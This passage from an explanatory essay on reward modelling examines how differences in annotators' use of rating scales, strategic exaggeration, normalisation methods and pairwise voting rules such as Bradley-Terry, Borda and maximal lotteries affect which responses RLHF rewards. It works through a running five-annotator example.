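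The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both in *Slipping Anchor?*, with data on older people in England who rated their own physical and mental functioning and also took objective tests. The results contradicted both assumptions, although a less demanding test of response consistency didn't reject that assumption for mental functioning.

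A developer could write vignettes and ask annotators to rate how satisfied the user in each one is. In one vignette, a user might ask for frank comments on a story, receive vague praise and have to ask again. If one annotator answers 3 and another answers 6, they probably use the numbers differently. But an annotator who hates vague praise may imagine a more annoyed user than one who doesn't mind it, and then the two aren't rating the same level of satisfaction.

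Vignettes of this kind show which numbers people give to the same described situation. Treating the difference between two situations as equally important for everyone requires a further assumption about welfare.

### The dispute over averaging happiness

Economists who study happiness average people's answers much as developers average annotators' scores, and they have argued about whether this is legitimate. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang considered surveys that ask people whether they are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The answers rank people but don't show how far apart the categories are.

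Their argument applies even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the second. The first group is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness h with eʰ stretches the top of the scale and changes the means to about 2.7 and 3.1, so the second group is now happier on average. Everyone keeps the same place in the order and would choose the same survey answer, so the survey can't show which version of the numbers is right.

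Bond and Lang showed that with bell curves like these, a transformation of this kind can always reverse the ranking of two groups unless their spreads are exactly equal. They then reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research. They also tested the hypothesis that different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale very unevenly, so that one step means far more than another. They argued from earlier evidence that people use such scales roughly evenly. In data from a large German household survey, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Ranking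 of Happiness Outcomes*, proposed comparing medians instead of means, since stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle.

Averaging annotators' scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are roughly even, and Kaiser and Vendrik make a good case that they are. But each person's steps could be even and still represent a different amount from another person's. Medians don't solve this problem, since they still compare different people's scores on one scale.

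Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) directly measured differences in scale use in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in the ratings would reflect how people used the scale. Scale use varied substantially between people and was correlated with demographics. Adjusting for this variation changed the results of some standard analyses of well-being but not others. The correlation with demographics is compatible with Raj's finding, since a correlation can be clear in a large sample and still explain little about any individual.

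### Exaggerating to gain influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that people may also score dishonestly, giving extreme feedback to pull the overall rating towards their own view, as some users of online rating systems do.

Averaging gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. In the five-annotator example, each of the three who prefer P can widen their gap from one point to nine by giving P a 10 and Q a 1. If two of them do so, the total in favour of P rises from 3 to 19, which beats the 14 in favour of Q. If all five annotators exaggerate as far as they can, P wins by 27 to 18, nine times the vote count of three to two. In a choice between two responses, adding up fully exaggerated scores gives the same result as majority rule, so the scores lose the information about strength of preference that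 made them attractive.

Whether annotators have a reason to exaggerate depends on the task. A paid worker who will never use the model gains little from changing its reward. In PRISM, the model a participant scored highest continued the conversation, so widening the gap between scores gained the participant nothing. Users who rate a product they rely on every day have more reason to exaggerate, especially if they know the developer trains on their ratings.

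Park and colleagues propose a remedy from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which honesty is in people's interest. Each annotator reports a probability distribution over the possible answers instead of a score, and the developer combines the distributions into one. Park and colleagues assume that annotators want the combined distribution to be close to their own and that they dislike paying costs. With suitable costs, each annotator does best by reporting honestly, and the combined distribution maximises total welfare as the model defines it.

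A standard mechanism of this type, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges each person for the loss their report imposes on others. Suppose the two annotators who prefer Q really prefer it by only one point each, so that honest scores favour P by 3 to 2. If one of them reports a gap of seven, Q wins by 8 to 3. Without that annotator, P would have won by 3 to 1, so the report leaves the others 2 points worse off in total. The annotator would have to pay 2 to gain 1, and does better by being honest.

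The protection fails if people coordinate. If both annotators report a gap of seven, Q wins by 14 to 3, and it would still win by 7 to 3 if either annotator were removed. Neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. The charges also have to be in something annotators value, such as deductions from their pay. But measuring everyone's gains in money lets a person who can easily afford the charge buy more influence.

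### Checks before averaging

A developer can find out how large the differences in scale use might be and whether they affect the result, but no test can fully separate how strongly annotators feel from how they habitually use the scale.

The most useful preparation is to give every annotator some of the same responses. In the colourisation study, the researchers used each participant's score for the original photograph as an anchor and subtracted it from that participant's score for the recoloured version. One anchor can correct for an offset. Estimating a slope takes at least two anchors of clearly different quality, because the slope is calculated from the difference between their scores. Good anchors are responses that annotators have little reason to disagree about, such as a correct answer and the same answer with an obvious mistake. The developer must then assume that each annotator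 uses the scale the same way for accuracy as for tone.

Suppose the three annotators who prefer P each rate the two anchors 2 points apart, and the two who prefer Q each rate them 8 points apart. If all five see the same difference between the anchors, one point from someone who prefers Q equals a quarter of a point from someone who prefers P. Q's advantage then shrinks from 14 points to 3.5, which still beats P's 3. But if the gap for those who prefer P were really 1.5 points, Q's advantage would be about 2.6 and P would win. A single rating on a ten-point scale can easily be off by half a point, so the developer needs several pairs of anchors.

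Repeat ratings show how large that error is. Kirk and colleagues had some participants score duplicate responses, and drew on the results to recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other on the 100-point slider as a tie. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 participants for a follow-up experiment, *PRISM-X* (2026), and asked them to rate four models from 0 to 100 and also to rank them. The model a person rated highest was also first in their ranking only 68.8% of the time. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones, was 0.57. Some of the mismatch may come from tied ratings, but a gap of a few points between two responses is weak evidence even about one person's order of preference.

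Ratings can also be checked against a second measure of how strongly people prefer a model. The *PRISM-X* participants also stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. Ratings and payments agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time. On average, participants rated the personalised fine-tuned model 5.78 points above the generic one and would pay $0.43 more for it, or about 7 cents a point. For the other two models, the figures were about 8 and 6 cents. On average, then, differences in rating correspond fairly well to differences in payment. A developer could calculate the same ratio for each annotator, though it also depends on how much money the person has.

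The easiest check is to compare how widely each annotator's scores are spread, provided that the dataset records who gave each score. Outsiders can't do this with HelpSteer2, because its public release doesn't identify individual annotators. Spreads are comparable only if people scored similar sets of responses. In PRISM, for example, scores became higher and closer together after the first turn, because participants were by then comparing two responses from a model they had already chosen. Comparing one annotator's spread across subjects also helps. A wide spread on everything, including trivial differences in wording, suggests a habit of scoring that way, while a wide spread on one subject suggests that the person cares about it.

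The scoring interface can prevent some differences in how annotators use the scale. Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces with 360 participants, who judged text summaries and colour edits to images. They recommend showing several options together and letting people rank them with a distance between each, which makes the relative size of the gaps explicit. One annotator can still make all the distances larger than another would, so anchors are still necessary.

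Estimating an individual's habits takes more scores than many annotators provide. In Raj's tests, shrinkage did worse than the common line with about three scores per person, and better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty scores per person to match the common line.

The last check is whether plausible differences in slope would change the winner. Among the five annotators, Q wins as long as no one's point is worth 14/3 (about 4.7) times as much as another's. If the anchors suggest that a point could be worth anywhere from half to twice a typical one, the largest possible ratio is 4, so Q still wins. If the range were from a third to three times, the ratio could reach 9 and P could win. For a large dataset, a developer can repeatedly draw a random slope for each annotator from the plausible range, recalculate the rewards, and record how often each winner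 changes. It also helps to repeat the analysis with a measure that ignores the size of the gaps. Kirk and colleagues did this when they studied how the choice of participants affects which model gets selected, and found qualitatively similar results with mean ratings and with the share of times that people chose a model.

When a comparison fails these checks, someone has to decide how to weigh the people involved. Deleting such comparisons would remove some of the closest conflicts from the training data.

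## Rescaling scores before averaging

A developer who can't tell how strongly annotators feel can still use normalisation, which rescales each annotator's scores to a common mean, range or spread before averaging. This requires no anchors or extra questions. But each method assumes that annotators are alike in some way, such as having the same average satisfaction or the same gap in satisfaction between their best and worst responses.

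A change to the five-annotator example shows what the procedures do. The three annotators who prefer P still score P, Q and R at 7, 6 and 1. The other two now use much less of the scale. Their scores for P, Q and R change from 2, 9 and 3 to 5, 6 and 5.14, which keeps the gaps in the same proportions. Q used to win by 36 points to 25, but P now wins by 31 to 30.

### Subtracting each annotator's mean

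The mildest correction removes each person's offset:

adjusted score = sᵢ(x) − mᵢ

where mᵢ is the mean of all the scores annotator i has given. It helps most when different people score different responses. In the earlier example of lenient and harsh annotators, the lenient ones gave responses X and Y a 9 and an 8, and the harsh ones gave them a 5 and a 4. If the lenient annotators average 7 over all their work and the harsh ones average 3, then X gets +2 and Y gets +1 from everybody, and it no longer matters who scored which response.

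Subtracting each annotator's mean score assumes that the responses each annotator saw were, on average, equally good for that person. If one team scores only an old model and another team scores only its replacement, both models end up with an average of zero, even if the new model is far better. An annotator whose language the model handles badly will also have a low mean, and subtracting it corrects for harsh scoring when the responses were actually worse, which removes information that a rule such as maximin would need.

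When everyone scores the same responses, offsets cancel anyway, so P stays one point ahead of Q.

### Z-scores

A z-score also divides by the annotator's standard deviation, dᵢ:

zᵢ(x) = (sᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / dᵢ

Every annotator's z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them assumes that everyone's satisfaction varies by the same amount across the responses they score. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.62 for each of the three annotators who prefer P and 0.44 for each of the other two, so a point from one of the two counts about six times as much as a point from one of the three. The totals are 0.94 for P, 4.33 for Q and −5.27 for R, so Q wins. The two annotators' original scores give the same totals, because z-scores remove any change in offset and slope.

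Dividing by a small standard deviation can make trivial differences look large. If an annotator gives 99 responses a 5 and one response a 6, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the 6 becomes a z-score of nearly 10. If another annotator's scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, a 1 and a 10 are only 3.6 apart after rescaling. A standard deviation estimated from a handful of scores is also unreliable, so Raj's method shrinks individual estimates towards the population's.

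### Scaling to a range from 0 to 1

Range scaling gives each annotator's lowest-scored response a 0 and the highest a 1:

uᵢ(x) = (sᵢ(x) − lowestᵢ) / (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ)

Rescaling each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the step from worst to best matters equally to everyone. The three annotators' scores each become 1 for P, 5/6 for Q and 0 for R. The other two annotators' scores each become 0 for P, 1 for Q and 1/7 for R, whether or not those two annotators compressed their original scores. The totals are 3 for P, 4.5 for Q and 0.29 for R, so Q wins.

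Q wins only if R is included, even though R itself has no chance of winning. If the developer leaves R out, the three annotators who prefer P each give it a 1 and Q a 0, and the other two do the opposite. P then wins by 3 to 2, matching the vote count. With only two responses, range scaling puts the same gap between the scores of every annotator who has a preference, so the result is majority rule. Z-scores also give majority rule, because each of these annotators gives one response +1 and the other −1.

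### Percentile ranks

Dividing an annotator's scores by a range or a standard deviation doesn't change the shape of their distribution, even if nearly all of them bunch at one end. In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger correction for a reward model that judges written critiques of edited images. Five trained raters had scored 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 for logicality, accuracy and usefulness. The team dropped one rater, whose scores were mostly high and barely varied, and converted the other four raters' scores in three steps.

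1. Replace each score with its percentile among all of that rater's scores. Responses with the same score share the midpoint of the percentiles they cover.
2. Average the percentiles that different raters gave to the same critique.
3. Convert the average to the corresponding point on a normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

Averaging percentiles assumes that every annotator's satisfaction has the same distribution, so any two annotators are equally pleased by responses in their own top tenths. Only the order of each annotator's scores affects the result. When every annotator scores every response, ranking by average percentile gives the same order as the Borda count. The last step changes the gaps between rewards but not their order.

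The table applies all of these procedures to the example with compressed scores.

| Procedure | P | Q | R | Winner | Winner without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 31 | 30 | 13.3 | P | P |
| Subtract each mean | 6.2 | 5.2 | −11.5 | P | P |
| Z-scores | 0.94 | 4.33 | −5.27 | Q | P |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.29 | Q | P |
| Percentiles on a normal curve | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.52 | Q | P |

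### One prompt or all of them

The developer must also choose which scores to rescale together. The philosophers Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a method narrow if it normalises within each decision and broad if it normalises across all of them. For annotators, a narrow method rescales each person's scores separately for each prompt, and a broad one rescales all of that person's scores together.

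They give two reasons to avoid narrow methods. One is that these methods produce cycles. For example, one annotator might rank A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B. If the developer rescales scores for two responses at a time, each comparison becomes a majority vote, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Their more important reason is that people care more about some decisions than others. If the two annotators who prefer Q give scores of 5 and 6 on this prompt but range from 1 to 10 on others, they probably don't care much about this one. Suppose all five annotators have a standard deviation of 2.5 over all their work. Dividing by it gives P an advantage of 3/2.5 = 1.2 and Q an advantage of 2/2.5 = 0.8, so P wins. But if the two who prefer Q give similar scores to everything, with a standard deviation of 0.5, Q's advantage is 2/0.5 = 4 against P's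 1.2, and Q wins. A narrow method makes Q win in both cases.

The results of a broad method depend on which prompts the developer collected. Adding many political prompts, for example, would increase the spread of scores from annotators who feel strongly about politics, and so reduce the weight of their points on every other subject. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord address the same problem by proposing a fixed probability distribution over all the options someone might face. They admit that this makes their method much harder to use, but they aim to describe the correct comparison, even if it is hard to calculate.

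### What comparisons of normalisations have found

The most careful test of whether normalising helps in practice comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators had marked errors as minor or major, and a formula turned these marks into scores. Some translators were harsher than others, apparently because they marked as major some errors that others considered minor.

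The researchers simulated many smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of the ratings, then measured how often one evaluation's ranking of translation systems agreed with every statistically significant difference in another. They compared raw scores with z-scores and with two methods that multiply each rater's scores by a constant. One gives every rater the same mean, and the other also gives more weight to raters who found more errors.

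Z-scores made the rankings more stable, but often only slightly. The gain was larger when some raters did far more work than others, or when different raters judged different systems' translations of the same document. In the German data, having one rater judge every system's translation of a document helped more than z-scores did, roughly doubling the chance of a stable ranking. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because they help most in studies that don't follow the paper's other advice.

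A smaller comparison in *ELQA* (2023) is consistent with this. For each of 75 questions about English, Behzad, Schneider and colleagues had evaluators rate two answers written by people and three by language models. Raw averages and z-scores ranked the five sources in the same order for both how well formed and how correct the answers were. The design made this likely, because each evaluator rated all five answers to a question, so differences in leniency cancelled out.

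Chen and colleagues report that percentile ranks did slightly better than raw averages or z-scores in leave-one-out tests of correlation. But like stability, correlation between raters doesn't show whether normalisation weighs people correctly. A method could score well on both stability and correlation even if it removed all information about how strongly people feel. Riley and colleagues warn that a more stable ranking may be further from the true one. These results therefore support normalising scores when raters aim at a common standard, as with translation errors or the accuracy of a critique, much more than when they are saying what they want.

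### Removing habit and removing feeling

If the two annotators who prefer Q dislike P intensely but rarely use the ends of a scale, their one-point gap understates their preference, and range scaling corrects it. If they hardly mind which response they get, the average of the raw scores correctly favours P, and range scaling makes each of their points count six times as much as a point from any of the other three. The scores are the same in both cases, so range scaling gives the same result.

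This trade-off affects every method that divides by a person's range or spread. The more a method removes differences in how people use the scale, the more it also removes differences in how much they care. Range scaling assumes that the distance from worst to best is worth the same to everyone, rather than that each point is. That is also a judgment about welfare. A developer might find it more reasonable, but normalising still involves a comparison between people.

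### The case for equal ranges

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that summing range-scaled utilities, which they call relative utilitarianism, is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms when people have preferences over gambles. The main change is to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In their abstract, they describe this as removing the requirement that the social ranking ignore changes in how intensely people prefer things.

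They also quote an argument that anyone who infers strength of preference from people's preferences has to violate independence. To learn that one person prefers P to Q more strongly than another prefers Q to P, we have to see how each compares P and Q with other options, such as R in the example. For the three annotators who prefer P, the gap between P and Q is only a sixth of the gap between P and R, while for the other two, the widest gap is between P and Q. On this view, the winner should change when R is removed, because the comparisons with R were the only evidence that the three cared little about the choice between P and Q.

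Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule with a shorter argument. They measure how strongly a person prefers one gamble to another on a scale from that person's worst outcome to their best. Suppose Ann finds one gamble as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst, and another as good as a 50% chance of each. The strength of her preference for the first gamble is then 0.3.

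Their argument starts with Harsanyi's theorem, under which the social ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities. They add an axiom of impartiality. If Ann prefers the first gamble with a strength of 0.3, Bob prefers the second with a strength of 0.3, and everyone else is indifferent, the two gambles tie. A tie means that

w_Ann × 0.3 = w_Bob × 0.3

so Ann and Bob have equal weights. The same reasoning applies to any two people, so everyone's weight is equal.

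The proof requires each person to have a preference between some pair of gambles that everyone else is indifferent between. The five annotators don't meet this condition, since three of them have identical scores. A group can meet it on a single prompt only if the prompt has more responses than the group has members. The argument therefore suits a method that covers many prompts together better than one that treats each prompt separately.

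Karni and Weymark say that their measure of strength rests on a normative judgment to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They follow Robbins, who thought equal capacity for satisfaction was an ethical principle that science couldn't demonstrate. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule in a third way, from axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of their best option against another's. Yet *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have criticised 0-to-1 scaling almost as often as they have used it.

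One criticism of range scaling is that annotators can still manipulate the result by changing a single score, although stretching all their scores has no effect. If two of the three annotators who prefer P lower their scores for Q from 6 to 1, the score they give R, Q's total falls from 4.5 to 2.83 and P wins with 3. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives and rewards some lies.

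### The case for equal variance

Sen objected to range scaling because other scales treat people just as symmetrically. For instance, one could set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord agree that symmetry alone isn't enough to choose a scale, but they think one can choose by asking which scale gives everyone an equal say. They write mainly about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same mathematical form as comparing people.

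Sen's scale fails their test because it gives different influence to people whose scores are mirror images of each other. Someone who finds most options good and a few terrible should have as much influence as someone who finds most options bad and a few wonderful. Range scaling passes that test but fails another because it depends only on each person's best and worst options.

For example, two annotators might each score 100 responses. The first gives half of them a 1 and the other half a 10. The second gives one response a 1 and one a 10, and splits the rest evenly between 5 and 6. Both annotators' scores have a range of 9, so dividing by the range doesn't change their relative influence. If the first prefers one response by 9 points and the second prefers the other by 1, the first still has nine times as much influence. Z-scores divide by the standard deviation instead, which is 4.5 for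 the first annotator and 0.81 for the second. The gaps become 2 and 1.24, so the first annotator has only 1.6 times as much influence.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe a similar case with moral theories. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Range scaling makes a single lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Under this scaling, she shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

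They then define equal say formally in two ways. Under the first definition, reasonable axioms can lead to equalising the range, the variance or the average distance from the median. Under the second, the axioms can lead to equalising the variance or the average gap between two options. They tentatively favour variance because it is the only measure in both lists and follows each time from the assumptions they consider most natural.

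Annotators are people, so the objection the philosophers consider, that fairness applies to people and not to theories, does not count against giving annotators equal say. A better objection is that some annotators have more at stake. A blind annotator who uses a screen reader may be unable to use badly formatted responses that sighted annotators find merely untidy. Rescaling everyone's scores to equal variance shrinks the wide gaps between the blind annotator's scores until they are, on average, no larger than anyone else's. If the developer normalises across all prompts, the blind annotator can still have more influence on formatting than on other subjects, but no more influence overall than someone who is mildly annoyed by many things.

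Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three: to estimate how much options really matter to different people, to stop people with very strong preferences from dominating, and to reach a fair compromise when there is no fact to estimate. The screen-reader case is a serious problem for the first purpose, but limiting each person's total influence is part of the aim of the other two.

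### Willingness to pay

A developer can ask annotators for a number that already has a meaning outside the scale, such as an amount of money, instead of rescaling scores afterwards. Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who made more than 25,000 judgments about pairs of responses. For each pair, the annotators picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. This took about 6–10% longer than only picking the better response.

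The motivation was their theorem about the limits of ordinal comparisons. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their pairwise votes are identical, so any training method gives them both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of the developers.

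With payments, the reward model can learn how much each improvement is worth. For a payment w to move from response y to response y′, training minimises

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

so the gap in reward approaches the gap in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to payments in the same way. On held-out data, the rewards implied by the adapted version predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than those from ordinary DPO. This shows that the payments contain consistent information that votes don't, but it is a favourable test, since only one of the two methods had trained on payments.

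A more independent test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for votes. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time. These results are good evidence that the size of a preference matters when trading off prompts against each other. They don't show how to trade off one person's preferences against another's, because Whitfill and Slocum assume that everyone is reporting on a single preference, the developer's.

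That assumption matters most when the paper calibrates annotators by dividing each one's payments by that person's standard deviation. The paper justifies this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one positive constant doesn't change which model is best. But the division uses a different constant for each annotator, and each pair in the training data came from only one annotator. If one annotator's standard deviation is $4 and another's is $1, an improvement the first values at $4 becomes 1 and an improvement the second values at $2 becomes 2, which reverses their order. The division is a sensible correction if both annotators are estimating the same developer's preference on similar sets of pairs, and the first just names larger amounts. If they are reporting their own preferences, it assumes that both care equally about the average pair.

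Leaving the payments in dollars raises a different problem, because a dollar means more to a poor annotator than to a rich one. In the original example, each of the three might pay $1 to get P instead of Q, and each of the other two might pay $7 to get Q. The totals are $3 and $14, so Q wins. If the two could afford only $1 each, P would win by $3 to $2, although nobody's feelings about the responses had changed. The payments in the study were also hypothetical, and some annotators stated values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars.

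Dividing by each person's standard deviation would remove the effect of wealth if wealth multiplied all of that person's payments by the same amount. It would also remove the effect of caring more about every response, so a developer who divides is assuming equal spreads, as with z-scores. Karni and Weymark's measure avoids differences in wealth by asking people to give up probability instead of money, since everyone has the same 100% to divide between their best and worst outcomes. But this is range scaling, which assumes those outcomes are equally far apart for everyone.

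## Voting on pairs instead of averaging scores

Rescaling scores replaces one assumption about how people compare with a different one. Pairwise votes avoid assumptions about how each annotator uses the score scale, because an annotator who prefers P to Q casts one vote for P whatever the offset or slope of that person's scores. But training still has to combine everyone's votes into one reward for each response, or into one policy, and every way of doing so gives people's preferences some weight relative to each other.

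### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard method fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that a voter picks response A over response B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards make the vote a coin toss, while a gap of 1 gives A about 73% of the votes. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all votes.

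The model describes one person who sometimes picks the worse response by mistake. If all annotators shared the same utilities and made such mistakes, enough votes would recover those utilities, apart from a constant. When annotators disagree, their votes may not match any set of rewards. In the five-annotator example, 60% prefer P to Q and everyone prefers Q to R. A single voter who chose at those rates would prefer P to R almost every time, but only 60% of the annotators do.

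### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Training has to compromise between the pairs, and the compromise follows the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often annotators prefer it to the other candidates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF with annotators who disagree.

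The proof assumes that the model can give each response any reward, that the developer samples all pairs equally often, and that there are enough votes to know the true shares. Here v(A, B) is the share of annotators who prefer A to B.

1. The slope of the average loss on one pair, with respect to r(A), is σ(r(A) − r(B)) − v(A, B). This is the predicted share of votes for A minus the actual share.
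2. At the minimum, A's slopes add up to zero across all its rivals, so its predicted shares have the same total as its actual shares. The actual total is A's Borda count divided by the number of annotators.
3. Now count A as tying with itself, which adds ½ to both totals. The predicted total becomes f(r(A)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(B)) over every response B, including A. The function f is the same for every response.
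4. Since f rises with t, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

In the example, Q has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest reward. If we fix P's reward at 0, the fit gives Q about 0.31 and R about −1.24. These rewards predict that Q beats P in 58% of votes, although only 40% of the annotators prefer Q to P. The fit gets this pair wrong because it matches each response's total wins, and Q's total includes a unanimous win over R.

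DPO leads to the same ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, relative to the reference model, DPO raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda counts the most.

If the developer samples some responses more often than others, a response's Borda count becomes the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly sampled rival, so the sampling can decide the winner. Q gets a higher reward than P only if R makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, because Q's only advantage is its better record against R. Adding three near-copies of P would reduce R's share to a sixth and make P win, although nobody's preferences had changed. This can easily happen, because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight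 to responses in crowded regions, but the developer must then decide how similar two responses have to be to count as near-copies.

Real reward models also can't set each response's reward independently, since the same parameters score all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with this restriction can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. A true Borda count never does this. The reward model can because changing its parameters to fit one pair also changes its predictions for others, so the total loss may be lower if it gets the unanimous pair wrong.

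### Majority labels and lotteries

Some developers have several annotators vote on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects have done this and treated the minority's votes as noise. The Borda theorem still applies, but every share is now 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is the Copeland rule. P beats both Q and R, while Q beats only R, so P wins. The same fifteen votes therefore favour Q if the developer trains on all of them and P if the developer takes majorities first. (Since P now wins every contest, larger gaps always fit better, and training needs a penalty to keep the rewards finite.)

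Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can represent. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this problem by training the policy on pairwise preferences without a reward for each response. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case chance, against any rival policy, of producing the response people prefer. In practice, developers approximate this by training the policy against versions of itself.

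For a single prompt, and without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the responses that no other set beats on average. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets a probability of 1, so P wins again. In a cycle, the lottery spreads probability over several responses. Suppose A beats B by 55% to 45%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 65% to 35%. The lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

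| What the developer does with the example | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores | 5.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | Q |
| Counts every vote (Borda) | 6 | 7 | 2 | Q |
| Fits Bradley-Terry rewards to every vote | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 | Q |
| Counts majority contests won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Finds the maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | P |

### Where the comparison between people goes

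These voting methods don't require an estimate of what a point is worth to each person, because every vote counts the same however strong the preference behind it. But if the developer aims to benefit people as much as possible, counting a mild preference the same as a strong one is itself a fairly implausible comparison between people.

The Borda count makes the same comparison between people as percentile normalisation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of candidate responses that the person likes less, then averages these shares. For the three annotators who prefer P, the Borda count places Q halfway between R and P, although their scores place Q five-sixths of the way from R to P.

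If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles shrink the extremes, so strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this can give too little weight to people who have a lot at stake, but that it also stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

One can coherently defend equal votes on the principle of political equality, without claiming anything about how much anyone benefits. But a developer who takes this position can't also describe the fitted reward as people's average utility, which many alignment researchers would like to do.

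Reading the reward as average utility requires a common unit, which Aouad and colleagues get by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. But a person's votes show only the size of their utility gaps relative to their noise, much as scores can't separate strong feelings from a steep slope. The equal-noise assumption is therefore what makes utilities inferred from votes comparable between people, as the equal-slope assumption does for scores.

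Voting doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. In the example, two of the three annotators who prefer P could vote for R over Q, even though they like R least. Q's count would fall from 7 to 5 and P would win with 6.

### A fitted reward with the wrong sign

Even if everyone is equally noisy, the fitted reward can differ badly from average utility. Aouad and colleagues imagine a choice between a new option and a default worth 0 to everybody. The new option has a utility of 1 for 70% of people and −M for the other 30%. If M is 10, its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, much worse than the default.

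The 70% vote for the option about 73% of the time, and the 30% almost never do. It gets 51.2% of all votes, so its fitted reward is about +0.05. Making M larger hardly changes this, because the 30% already vote against the option nearly every time. The loss in average utility can therefore grow without limit while the reward stays positive.

Aouad and colleagues also derive each person's influence when utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the differences between sampled responses follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their votes. People with firmer preferences get less weight because their votes vary less. Someone who picks one response with probability p has a vote variance of p(1 − p), which is about 0.20 when p is 73% and 0.05 when p is 95%.

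Under the paper's formula, as someone's preferences become very strong, their weight falls in proportion, so their total influence levels off. The paper concludes that this influence shrinks to nothing, which is a stronger result than the formula implies. Even so, the formula is very different from a mean, in which influence keeps growing with the strength of the preferences.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. Ordinary training fits the share of votes each response in a pair received, while the sign estimator fits only which response most voters chose. This recovers the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every way people depart from the average preference, equally many depart by the same amount in the opposite direction.

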